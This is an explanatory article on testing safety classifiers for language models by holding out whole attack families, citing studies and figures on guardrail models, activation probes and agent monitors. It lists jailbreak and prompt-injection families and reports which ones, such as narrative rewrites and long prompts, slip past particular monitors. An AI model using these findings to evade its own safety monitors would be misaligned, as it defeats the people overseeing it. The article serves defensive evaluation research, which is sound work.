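# Holding out whole attack families when evaluating safety classifiers

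## Safety classifiers, attack families and test splits

A safety classifier is a model or rule that labels a prompt, a response or an action as harmful or acceptable. Companies use these classifiers alongside large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably stop people who try to get around the refusal. Most classifiers learn from examples of known attacks. They often score almost perfectly on new examples of those attacks but miss many attacks of kinds they weren't trained on, so a test result depends heavily on which attacks the testers set aside. One option is to hold out a whole attack family, which means training the classifier without any examples of one attack method and then measuring how many attacks of that kind it catches. The quality of classifiers now affects when companies release models.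 In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the passage.

### Three forms of classifier

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these defences, distinguishes classifiers that check the prompt before it reaches the model, those that read the model's internal state while it computes, and those that check the response before the user receives it. If a classifier detects a problem, the system sends a refusal instead of the model's response. The simplest classifiers are rules, such as a list of forbidden words, but most current ones are learned models.

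A guardrail model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled examples to judge safety. According to *TRACE* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard models evaluate both prompts and responses and return a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2025) describes using more than 1.19 million human-written and synthetic samples to train a guardrail with a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context. The team also paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of similar wording, for example a request about making a bomb with one about making a cake. Without such pairs, a classifier may learn a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to harm, such as the word "make".

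A probe is a small classifier that developers train on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that probes add little computation because the monitored model has already produced the activations. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 trainable parameters. The probe gives a harm score after every token (a word or piece of a word), and the system raises an alert at the first token whose score exceeds a threshold. At a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of benign conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, against 72.7% for a large language model that read the text.

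That competitor is an example of the third form, the prompted language model. Developers write an instruction asking a general-purpose model whether a text is harmful, append the text, and use software to read the answer. They need no labelled attacks, so they cannot hold a family out of the training data as they can with a guardrail or a probe. Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost. Developers therefore combine the forms. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of inputs, to a prompted Gemini model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe an Anthropic system in which a probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a second stage, where a probe and a fine-tuned classifier judge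 them together.

### Attack families

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. An attack family is a set of attacks that share a method or idea, whatever harm the attacker wants. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) used each of their attack methods to rewrite the same 264 requests, covering eleven hazards such as violent crime and privacy. Holding out a family from such a collection removes a method from the training data but leaves the subject matter in place.

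Seven families recur in the literature:

- Role-play framing casts the model as a character without scruples. A well-known prompt of this kind, which *TERM* (2026) includes among its test attacks, has the model act as an unfiltered and amoral assistant.
- Machine-optimised suffixes are strings that a program attaches to a request and alters token by token, keeping the changes that make the model more likely to comply. The result is often unreadable, and a filter for improbable text can catch it.
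- In attacker-model rewriting, a second language model rephrases the request, checks the target's reply and tries again.
- Translation moves the request into a language in which the model's safety training is weaker. Wang and colleagues give Zulu as an example.
- Encoding hides the request in a cipher or other code, which the model has to undo in order to answer.
- Decomposition breaks a harmful request into pieces that look innocent one at a time, either within a single prompt or over several turns of a conversation.
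- Prompt injection works through data. The attacker hides instructions in an email, a web page or a tool's output, and an AI agent that processes the data may follow them.

Researchers have not agreed on one list of attack families. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) sorts malicious inputs into four groups: harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden system information. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) uses twelve families for jailbreaks alone, three of which are persuasive paraphrases that differ in which model generated them. The choice of list matters for any claim about "unseen" attacks, because a tester who holds out one set of persuasive paraphrases but leaves the other two in the training data has removed little from it.

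### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Probes and many guardrail models give each input a score, with higher scores for inputs that look more harmful. The system flags inputs that score above a threshold. The detection rate (also "true-positive rate" or "recall") is the share of attacks that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduces either. A detection rate means little without the FPR, because a classifier could detect every attack by flagging every input.

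Developers usually start by choosing a target FPR, α. They then collect a calibration set of benign prompts and place the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of the scores on that set. With 1,000 prompts and a target of 1%, ten prompts score above the threshold. The target holds only for traffic like the calibration set. Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold for a probe on Meta's Llama-2 model to flag 5% of prompts from a curated set of instructions, and the probe then flagged 19.8% of benign prompts from real users.

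Some guardrails give testers no score on which to set a threshold. In the comparison that *DARWIN* (2026) reports, the software reads only the word "safe" or "unsafe" from Llama Guard 3. A classifier used this way has one detection rate and one false positive rate, so testers cannot easily compare it with another at an equal false positive rate. For Google's ShieldGemma, the decision comes from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token, which testers could also use as a score.

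Low false-positive rates (FPRs) matter because nearly all traffic is benign. At an FPR of 1%, a million benign prompts produce 10,000 false alarms, each a legitimate request that is refused or sent to a reviewer. If the same traffic also contains 100 attacks and the classifier detects 90 of them, fewer than 1% of flags are real attacks. The Anthropic system that Cunningham and colleagues describe flagged 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 inputs per million, while its predecessor refused 0.38%, or 3,800 per million. With 500 false alarms and the same 90 detections, about 15% of flags would be real attacks.

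Many papers summarise a classifier with the AUROC (or AUC), a single number that doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random benign input, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A classifier with a high AUROC can still be useless at the threshold a company would choose. If 2% of benign prompts, perhaps questions from security professionals, score above every attack and the other 98% score below every attack, the AUROC is 0.98. But a threshold that allows an FPR of 1% has to fall among those top-scoring benign prompts, above every attack, so the detection rate is zero.

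### Four tests on one collection

Suppose a developer has gathered 600 attacks over six months, along with several thousand benign prompts from the same period.

| Family | January–March | April–June | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play framing | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Translation | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Encoding | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Machine-optimised suffixes | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| All attacks | 300 | 300 | 600 |

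The usual procedure is a random split, in which the developer trains on a randomly chosen 80% of the pooled examples and tests on the rest. About 40 role-play attacks end up among the 120 test attacks, and about 160 others end up in training, quite possibly built from the same templates. The test therefore measures how well the classifier detects more of what it was trained on. That is worth knowing because attackers do reuse old methods, but it doesn't show how well the classifier would detect attacks from a fifth family.

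The developer can use leave-one-family-out to test how well the classifier would detect a method absent from its training data. In each of four rounds, the developer trains a separate classifier on three families and measures its detection rate on the fourth. In the first round, the classifier trains on the 400 translation, encoding and suffix attacks and is tested on the 200 role-play attacks. If the developer's classifier detects 95% of encoding attacks when trained on that family and 60% when not, at the same FPR, the holdout gap for encoding is 35 percentage points.

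The held-out family has to stay out of every decision made while developing the classifier, including the choice of settings on validation data. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) excludes the family from both training and validation, and divides the benign prompts into separate training, validation and test sets. Kramár and colleagues similarly held out broader categories, using existing jailbreaks and the output of automated red teaming (attacks that a program generates to test the system) only in their test data.

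When a collection is made up of existing datasets, testers can instead hold out one dataset at a time, a method called leave-one-dataset-out (LODO). Fomin trains a classifier on all datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. These include benign datasets, so the procedure also measures how often the classifier raises false alarms on harmless text from an unfamiliar source. In Fomin's results, accuracy under LODO differs from accuracy on ordinary test sets by 1 to 25 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

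Splitting by date imitates deployment. The developer trains on the 300 attacks from January to March and tests on the 300 from April to June, dividing benign prompts at the same date. The score estimates how a classifier finished at the end of March would have performed over the next three months. Those months bring a family absent from the earlier data (the suffixes), new wording within the old families and a different mix of those old families. Ordinary users' requests may also change. Researchers use the term concept drift for such changes over time, whether in a classifier's inputs or in how those inputs relate to the correct label. A single overall score combines the effects of all these changes, so the developer has to break it down by family to see whether the suffixes alone account for a fall.

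All three of these tests use attacks written before the test began. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. To test against one, the developer can train the classifier on all 600 attacks, freeze it, and let people or programs try to get past it, learning from each failure. This measures how hard the classifier is to beat, and the unit is different. Cunningham and colleagues count serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries that their testers submitted. Recorded attacks cannot replace a live attacker, even if they were adaptive when first made. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had adapted to their language model and estimated that the probe cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the recorded attacks could not change in response to the probe. Fomin treats static shifts in the data and adaptive attackers as separate problems, each needing its own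 test before deployment.

### Five views on which test to trust

Researchers who accept all these definitions still disagree about which result should count. Some think well-built classifiers generalize to new attacks, so good training data and design matter more than an especially severe split. Others favor holding out whole families or datasets, because a random split leaves attacks closely related to the test attacks in the training data and so inflates the score. A third group, drawing on malware and spam detection, requires test data to be newer than training data, because a deployed filter faces attacks its developers could not yet have collected. Others expect some new attacks to get through regardless of the test result, and would measure how quickly developers can recover once they have a few examples. The strictest researchers accept only tests in which the attacker adapts to the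 classifier.

These views differ on whether a classifier that fails on held-out data has missed the attack itself, or had learned to recognise its training datasets instead of the harm. They also differ on whether average scores hide particular attack families that the classifier misses.

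## The view that well-built classifiers carry over to new attacks

On the most optimistic of the five views, a classifier that has learned to recognise harmful requests should lose little performance on an attack family missing from its training data. A person who wants malware from a chatbot can present the request as role-play, translate it or attach a string of gibberish, but the attack can succeed only if the chatbot can still identify the request. The classifier should therefore still be able to recognise it too. This argument applies especially to probes, because they read the activations of the same model that has to interpret the request. It is weakest for decomposition, where no single message need contain anything harmful.

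Supporters can also argue that no company would ship the classifier that a leave-one-family-out test measures. The developer in the example above would train the shipped classifier on all 600 attacks, while the round that holds out role-play scores a classifier trained without a third of them. If most attackers copy published methods, the ordinary test better predicts what the shipped classifier will catch. Even for a method nobody has used before, the held-out score should be slightly too low, because the shipped classifier is trained on one more family than any classifier in the leave-one-family-out test.

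High scores on held-out families would support this view, but they can have other causes. The held-out family may closely resemble one that stayed in training. The benign test prompts may also come from the same sources as the benign training prompts, which would let the classifier score well by flagging any text unlike the benign prompts it was trained on.

### Repeated questions and plain requests

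The highest held-out score comes from a classifier that doesn't take the words of an attack as input. Developers give a model hidden instructions called a system prompt, and some attackers try to extract it by asking repeatedly in different ways. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* describes AdvGuard, a defence designed to detect these repeated attempts. It converts each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and links the query to the most similar earlier one in the session if the two are close enough. Repeated rephrasing builds a cluster of linked queries, while unrelated questions mostly stay unconnected. Once a cluster reaches 30 queries and its total similarity is statistically unusual, a small neural network classifies it from the pattern and strength of the links.

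The held-out test used four attack families, each from a different program or prompt set. LeakAgent trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, PLeak searches for effective queries on stand-in models, PromptFuzz mutates existing prompts, and the last family repeatedly paraphrases its requests. In each round, the network was trained on three families and tested on the one left out. It detected every attack in three rounds and 99.90% in the round that held out PLeak. The mean detection rate was 99.98%, with no false alarms. Each round had about 2,000 test clusters, half of them attacks, so the PLeak figure is roughly one missed cluster.

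The four programs write their queries in quite different ways, but the network measures long runs of similar queries, which all four produce, so the attack families are closely alike on that measure. An attacker who extracted the system prompt with a single well-made query would never produce a cluster. AdvGuard leaves such cases to a separate classifier that checks each prompt, and the held-out test did not cover that classifier.

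The benign test prompts were new to the network but came from the same pool as its training prompts. AdvGuard's other tests suggest the choice of benign text matters. When the researchers mixed attacks into five different streams of benign prompts, the complete system's detection rate ranged from 91.14% to 100%. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the system flagged 3.40% of benign queries when attacks from all four families were mixed in. These tests covered the whole system, not just the network, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but changing the benign stream seems to have hurt performance more than removing an attack family.

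Training a defence without any jailbreaks tests more directly whether it has learned to recognise harm. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *AttentionSwitch*, with a defence that works inside the model. A language model contains many attention heads, components that pass information between tokens. AttentionSwitch leaves the model's weights unchanged, selects 20% of the heads and multiplies each selected head's output by a factor between 1/5 and 5. It recomputes the factors at every token of the prompt, so it can amplify a head in one prompt and dampen it in another. Training adjusts the choice of heads and the factors together until the model refuses the harmful examples and answers the benign ones as before. The defence produces no label, so a refused attack counts as a detection and a refused benign prompt counts as a false alarm.

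The training set had only 15 harmful prompts and 15 benign ones. In the main version, the harmful prompts came equally from three families: plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and suffixes from GCG, a widely used method of optimising text by machine. In another version, all 15 were plain requests. Obidov and colleagues tested both on 2,115 harmful prompts of nine types, using five language models. The version trained on plain requests rejected 96.44% on average, compared with 96.58% for the version trained on three families. Training only on human-written jailbreaks gave 98.32%, and training only on GCG gave 97.18%. At this scale, training on a mix of attack methods brought no visible benefit.

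That result is about as favourable to this view as one could expect. But even without the defence, the five models rejected 71.2% of the harmful prompts on average, and the refusals used in training imitated the models' existing ones. The fifteen examples probably strengthened an ability the models already had from safety training, which a classifier trained from scratch would lack.

The nine attack types were also less varied than their number might suggest. Six of them, including GCG, rely on machine-optimised strings of tokens. In the three-family comparison, five of the six types absent from training rely on such strings, like GCG. The exception was PAIR, in which an attacker model rewrites the request. The version trained on plain requests rejected 93.8% of PAIR attacks on average, but only 84.68% on DeepSeek's model. This was still a large gain over the undefended DeepSeek model, which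 rejected 37.87%.

The benign tests were partly new. The models answered 98.52% of the ordinary instructions, which came from Stanford Alpaca. XSTest consists of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to shoot a goal in football. The models refused 8.64% of these before the defence and 10.32% after it, so most of the false refusals were already present.

All these attacks targeted the undefended models. When Obidov and colleagues ran GCG and PAIR directly against models defended with plain-request training, the average rejection rate for the two methods fell from about 94.7% to 85.23%.

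### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran a harder test of their probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, because the benign text changed along with the attacks. The training data included 1,928 short attack prompts and 1,206 ordinary harmless prompts, but only 41 multi-turn attack conversations. The ordinary harmless prompts used for training came from one Google product, while those used for testing were coding requests from another. The team set the thresholds using requests unrelated to coding.

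Four test sets had no counterpart in training:

- Long attacks placed a harmful request at the start or end of a very long prompt, or just before its last block of code.
- Long benign prompts surrounded a harmless coding request with whole software repositories, for an average of more than 900,000 tokens.
- Published jailbreaks applied a list of known methods, such as appending a suffix, to the harmful requests in the short test set.
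- Narrative rewrites wove a harmful request into a story. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them, and another model checked that they still drew a harmful answer.

The probes all score individual tokens and combine those scores into one score for the prompt, and the method of combining them mattered a great deal. The simplest design, the mean-pooled linear probe, multiplies each token's activations by one set of learned weights and averages the results over the whole prompt. The moving-average probe trains in the same way, but in use it keeps a running average dominated by the last few tokens and takes the highest value that average reaches. An attention probe passes the activations through a small neural network and learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but it still averages over the whole prompt. The probe the team selected for further experiments computes such weighted averages within every window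 of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest.

The table compares these four designs with a prompted language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The second column applies only to the probes.

| Test set | Kind in training? | Linear, mean | Linear, moving average | Attention | Selected | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | | |
| Short attacks | Yes | 13.69% | 11.37% | 9.98% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
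| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | 63.32% | 5.41% | 35.91% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Long attacks | No | 99.13% | 1.73% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Published jailbreaks | No | 70.48% | 2.95% | 2.40% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Narrative rewrites | No | 47.56% | 14.15% | 43.39% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| **Benign inputs flagged** | | | | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | Yes | 1.05% | 1.01% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Multi-turn security conversations | Yes | 8.20% | 75.41% | 3.28% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
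| Long benign prompts | No | 0.5% | 13.55% | 0.0% | 1.23% | 0.7% |

On short attacks, which were the kind best represented in training, the mean-pooled linear probe missed only about five percentage points more than the selected probe. On published jailbreaks, the difference was 68 points. The jailbreaks disguised the same requests that made up the short test set, so the disguise alone raised the linear probe's miss rate from 13.69% to 70.48%. The selected probe missed fewer requests with the disguise than without it. A developer who had tested only on short attacks would have had little reason to prefer one probe to the other. So even if well-built classifiers do carry over to new attacks, the developer would have needed to test on unfamiliar attacks to tell which classifier was well built.

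Averaging explains much of the difference. Suppose each of the 20 tokens in a harmful request scores +3, and a jailbreak adds 180 tokens that score −1 each. The average is (60 − 180)/200 = −0.6, which is below a threshold of zero, but the highest-scoring ten-token window still averages +3. The moving-average probe is good evidence for this explanation, because it differs from the mean-pooled probe only in how it combines the scores after training, and that change cut the miss rate on jailbreaks from 70.48% to 2.95%. The linear probe had apparently learned to recognise the harmful requests, but averaging let the jailbreak tokens' low scores offset the requests' high ones.

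Taking the highest score also produces false positives, because a few suspicious words are enough to flag a prompt. The moving-average probe flagged 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, which would make it useless in practice. Learned weights and fixed windows kept the selected probe's rate to 11.48%.

Long prompts provide the best evidence that design can make up for missing training data. The attention probe did well on jailbreaks but missed 87.88% of long attacks, because hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens each received a little weight. Adding long prompts to its training data cut the misses to 1.34%, so the holdout gap was more than 86 percentage points. The selected probe, which had trained on no long prompts, missed 3.03%. Choosing a better design also reduced the team's weighted error far more than the usual practice of training a probe many times from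 random starting points and keeping the best. That practice lowered the error by a median of 0.003, while moving from the linear probe to the best design lowered it from 0.064 to 0.025.

But the team knew that long prompts were a problem and designed probes to handle them. It also chose its probe after comparing designs on the test sets, so those sets influenced the choice even though they weren't used for training. This probably makes little difference to the result on jailbreaks, where the ordinary attention probe did equally well. The result on long prompts, however, shows how well developers can prepare for a change they expect, and they may have no chance to prepare for a new attack family.

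The selected probe, however, missed 42.46% of narrative rewrites, barely fewer than the attention probe and only five points fewer than the linear one. A suffix often leaves the request intact, so some ten-token window still contains a recognisable part of it. A story can spread the request over many sentences and change its vocabulary, so perhaps no window looks much like an attack from the training data. If so, none of the token scores would be high, and changing how the probe combines them wouldn't help.

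This is a problem for the argument from understanding, because the harmful requests remained in the rewrites, as the argument predicts, but were not easy to detect. A rewrite passed the check only if Gemini's answer to it was at least as harmful as the answer that a version without safety training gave to the original request. Gemini had therefore evidently understood the requests in the stories, yet the probe, which read activations from a middle layer of the same model, often failed to detect them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text itself, still missed 20.65%.

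A probe found by an automated search over designs missed only 27.61% of the rewrites, with few false alarms. But it missed 11.28% of published jailbreaks, more than four times as many as the selected probe. Kramár and colleagues found no design that was best on every test set, and concluded that broad generalisation needs diverse training data as well as a good design.

The miss rates also depend on how many false alarms the developers will accept, so a classifier can appear to carry over to new attacks at one threshold but not at another. The team's main results weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and an earlier version weighted it fifty times as heavily. Under that stricter setting, the selected probe flagged 0.21% of ordinary requests instead of 0.7%, but it missed 7.67% of published jailbreaks and 69.61% of narrative rewrites. Its miss rate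 was about five percentage points higher than in the main results on the jailbreaks, which it handled well, and 27 points higher on the rewrites, which it handled badly.

### Monitoring agents

Classifiers that monitor agents can use evidence beyond text. When an agent opens a file or connects to a server, its software makes a system call, a request to the operating system's core, or kernel. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded these calls alongside the agent's transcript and its list of tools in 4,047 sessions. They sorted the attacks into seven families, such as credential theft and command injection, and held out one family at a time. They also held out benign sessions from the hosts that had contributed the attacks, so that they tested the classifiers on unfamiliar examples of both attacks and benign sessions.

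A small language model fine-tuned only on summaries of the system calls achieved the best result, an AUROC of 0.922. XGBoost, a decision-tree method, reached 0.850 using system calls and application evidence together. Its inputs were counts, such as the number of distinct files and network addresses, and included no names that could identify a particular attack. These scores are well above chance, but AUROC does not measure the detection rate at a usable threshold.

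King and colleagues also tested language models that had no training on the task but received labelled reference sessions in their instructions. In the ordinary test, the references covered all seven families. In the held-out test, they came only from families other than the one under test, but they still helped the models recognise attacks from that family. When the models saw both kinds of evidence, these references raised the AUROC by 8.2 to 20.9 percentage points compared with the same instructions without references.

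A classifier can carry over to a new attack only if the attack leaves evidence in the data the classifier sees. In the ordinary test, classifiers that saw only application evidence averaged an AUROC of 0.586 on agents that secretly copied data into logs, while those that saw only system calls averaged 0.976. For attacks that planted instructions in retrieved documents, the averages were 0.906 with application evidence and 0.703 with system calls. King and colleagues also list attacks that leave no trace in either record, such as signals hidden in the timing of calls, and more training on other families would not help a classifier detect those.

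A further experiment tested the classifiers on a different agent, which ran on different software, using attack families they had been trained on. Three of the four types of classifier had average AUROCs between 0.842 and 0.998, but the fourth, a pretrained model for tabular data called TabPFN, fell to 0.662. King and colleagues traced the fall to a single input, the number of distinct files in the system's temporary folder. The original agent's software wrote files there in every session, while 57% of sessions with the new agent had none. Holding out attack families could not have exposed this weakness, because all seven families had run on the same software.

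### Training on every known family

The practical argument assumes that a shipped filter has trained on every known family, and the Gemini study gives two reasons to doubt this. The first is that some families are expensive to train on. Kramár and colleagues knew that attackers could hide requests in long prompts, but left such prompts out of the training data for most of their probes because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens would not all fit in the training hardware's memory, and including them made training 22 times as expensive. A better probe design made up for the omission in this case. Developers who retrain often, or who compare thousands of candidate designs, will have the same reason to leave out other expensive families.

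The second is that a classifier can train on a family and still learn it poorly. Multi-turn attacks were in the training data, yet the selected probe missed 26.25% of them, about three times its miss rate on short attacks. The 41 training conversations may have been too few. An ordinary test could easily fail to reveal the problem. If a developer pooled those conversations with the 1,928 short attacks and tested on a random fifth, about eight conversations would be in the test set. Missing all eight would lower the overall detection rate by only two percentage points.

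## The view that whole families or datasets must be held out

Attackers and dataset builders often paste many different requests into the same template, so a random split puts copies of that template in both the training and test sets. On this view, the resulting near-perfect score measures how well the classifier recognises sources it saw in training. Testers have to hold out a whole family or dataset from training to find out how well the classifier would do on a new source.

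### Near-copies in the test set

Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, compared the two kinds of split on 5,441 synthetic prompts. Most of the prompts combine one of 12 tasks, such as summarising, with one of 48 short documents and an inserted instruction that may be malicious or harmless. Akhi fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, to distinguish malicious instructions from harmless ones. On a random tenth of the training pool, the classifier labelled every prompt correctly. Akhi then kept three types of attack out of training: instructions in codes such as base64, instructions split into pieces, and instructions in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5% on a test where flagging every prompt would have scored 66.0%.

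Of the randomly chosen test prompts, 70.1% began with the same 50 characters as some training prompt. These shared openings rarely give away the label, because malicious and harmless prompts open with the same tasks. The classifier's errors on the second test are better evidence of why its performance fell. That test also used new documents and new wording for the attack types that remained in training, and the classifier still caught every malicious instruction placed inside a document or just after one, but only 18.2% of the coded instructions. When Akhi added just 24 coded and split instructions to the training data, performance on the subset used for this comparison rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Neither a larger training set nor a larger model had a comparable effect. The fall therefore came mostly from the missing attack types, with little due to new wording.

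A held-out score depends on both the model and the attacks it was trained on, so the low score does not show that DeBERTa-v3 is incapable of detecting coded instructions. ProtectAI v2, a public detector based on the same model, caught all 300 of them without any training on Akhi's data, probably because its own training data covered such attacks.

Testers can also measure the effect of near-duplicates directly. Many use cross-validation, which divides the data into, say, five parts and trains five classifiers, testing each on the part it did not see. *Gate AI* (2026) does this twice, once assigning prompts to parts individually and once keeping each cluster of near-duplicates in the same part. The difference between the two scores shows how much the near-duplicates raised the score. But prompts from one dataset can share a layout and vocabulary without being near-duplicates, and only holding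 out the whole dataset removes that advantage.

### Leave-one-domain-out testing

The procedure comes from research on image recognition, where a domain is a source or style of picture. PACS, a standard collection, shows the same kinds of object in photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization* (2023) describes the usual protocol, which leaves out one domain at a time and averages the results. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) reached 97.8% accuracy with ordinary training when photographs were left out, but 78.0% when cartoons were. The average over the four domains, 85.7%, doesn't show this gap, so *DGSAM* (2025) also reports the standard deviation across domains.

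Fomin applied the protocol to prompt attacks, citing Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz as well as *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues. The problem is worse for prompts in one respect, because many prompt datasets contain only attacks or only benign text, and a classifier that can identify such a dataset can infer the label. In image classification, by comparison, knowing that a picture is a cartoon is almost no help in predicting whether it shows a dog.

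Using an average holdout gap to forecast the gap on future attacks assumes that the tested families and the future ones come from a common pool. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that researchers make the same kind of assumption when they choose a classifier's settings by holding out each training domain in turn and keeping the settings with the best average. They call such assumptions untestable. The assumption is harder to accept for attacks than for images, since attackers may choose their next method precisely because current filters miss it.

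Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also asked why anyone should expect a network trained on photographs to classify cartoons, when it would be easier to collect and label a few cartoons. Developers of safety classifiers can collect examples of a new attack too, but only after somebody has used it.

### Fomin's seventeen rounds

Fomin, whose study appeared in February 2026, collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them attacks. Two use the same system prompt and pursue the same goal, extracting a password, so Fomin merged them for the test and ran 17 rounds. Six of the resulting datasets contain only attacks, five contain only benign text and six contain both. The main classifier is a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B. It reads the activations of the model's last layer at the final token of the user's message. Fomin defines the result of each round as

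LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

where Dᵢ is the dataset left out, f₋ᵢ is the classifier trained on all the others, and M is a measure such as accuracy. For an overall figure, Fomin pooled the scores from every round and computed one AUROC.

Cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.996, and leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation gave 0.912. A random benign prompt outscored a random attack 0.4% of the time under cross-validation and 8.8% of the time under LODO. Fomin repeated the comparison on three other language models. Cross-validation gave an AUROC above 0.99 on all four models, and the drop under LODO ranged from 8.0 points on Gemma-3-27B to 16.5 on Qwen-3.5-2B.

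Some of this fall may come from the pooling. Under LODO, the 17 classifiers have different training data, so their scores may not share a scale, but the pooled AUROC compares attacks scored by one classifier with benign prompts scored by another. The best threshold for a single dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. AUROCs within one dataset avoid this problem because all the scores come from one classifier. These ranged from 0.655 to 0.994 for the mixed datasets, so the pooling cannot account for all the failures.

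For each of the other three models, Fomin also picked the layer and token position with the best overall LODO accuracy. This lets the held-out data influence the design, so the LODO accuracies for these models are probably slightly too high.

Six datasets come with official test sets, so Fomin could compare LODO with an ordinary test for each. The two tests use somewhat different samples.

| Dataset | Contents | Ordinary test accuracy | LODO accuracy |
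|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Half attacks, half benign | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire | 40% attacks | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Business emails, all benign | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 37% attacks | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 30% attacks | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The Enron row would worry a company most. Every Enron email is benign, so the false-positive rate is one minus accuracy, and it rises from 0.8% to 17.4% when Enron is held out of training. Removing Enron may also have changed what the classifier learned from the remaining data. Two of the other datasets, LLMail and BIPIA, contain attacks hidden in emails, and nearly all their samples are malicious. A classifier trained on them without Enron could easily learn to treat emails as dangerous.

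Results also vary between datasets that contain similar attacks. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet the probe detected 90.8% of one and 42.8% of the other when each was left out. Results vary between language models too. InjecAgent contains 1,054 attacks hidden in the output of an agent's tools. When it was left out, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of these attacks, and a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none. On the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, the rate was 28.7% at a middle layer and 64.8% at the last layer. The cross-validation scores were all above 0.99, so developers could not have used them to predict these detection rates.

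The gap remains when datasets with only one label are removed. A classifier can score perfectly on those by recognising the source, so Fomin repeated the comparison using only datasets with both labels. Excluding BIPIA, which is 95% attacks, the average gap on the other five was 12.5 points.

### Coefficient retention

To find out what the probe relied on, Fomin needed inputs that a person can interpret, so the study used a sparse autoencoder. This second network rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, nearly all zero at any given token, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. The autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, of which 47 are active on an average token. A simple classifier using these features identified a prompt's source dataset correctly 96.6% of the time, against a baseline of 5.6%. With raw activations, it was correct 89.1% of the time.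 A safety classifier could therefore use the source dataset as a shortcut, but this result alone does not show that it does.

Fomin's evidence on that point is a measure called coefficient retention. A linear classifier gives each feature a coefficient, which is positive if the feature counts towards "malicious". Fomin trained one classifier on all the datasets and another without each dataset in turn, and then compared the coefficients:

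rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the coefficient of feature j with all the data, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its coefficient without dataset i. The minimum corresponds to the dataset on which the feature depends most. A retention near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out, and a negative retention means its coefficient changes sign.

One feature in the study is more active on attacks than on benign prompts, yet its retention is only 3%. Suppose its coefficient is 5.0 when trained on all the data. Leaving out one dataset at a time might, for most datasets, give a coefficient between 4.0 and 5.0, or 80% to 100% of the original. Leaving out the jayavibhav dataset would reduce it to 0.15, which is 3% of the original. Nearly all the feature's weight depended on that one dataset, which a developer could not have guessed from how often the feature fires on attacks.

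Fomin also uses retention to explain individual decisions. A feature's contribution to a score is its activation times its coefficient, so an activation of 2 would contribute 10 in this example. Multiplying by the retention cuts that to 0.3, and the feature drops out of the list of reasons for the flag.

Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By that standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B (28%), and 22 of 50 were on Gemma-3-27B (44%). The share depends heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, it is 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

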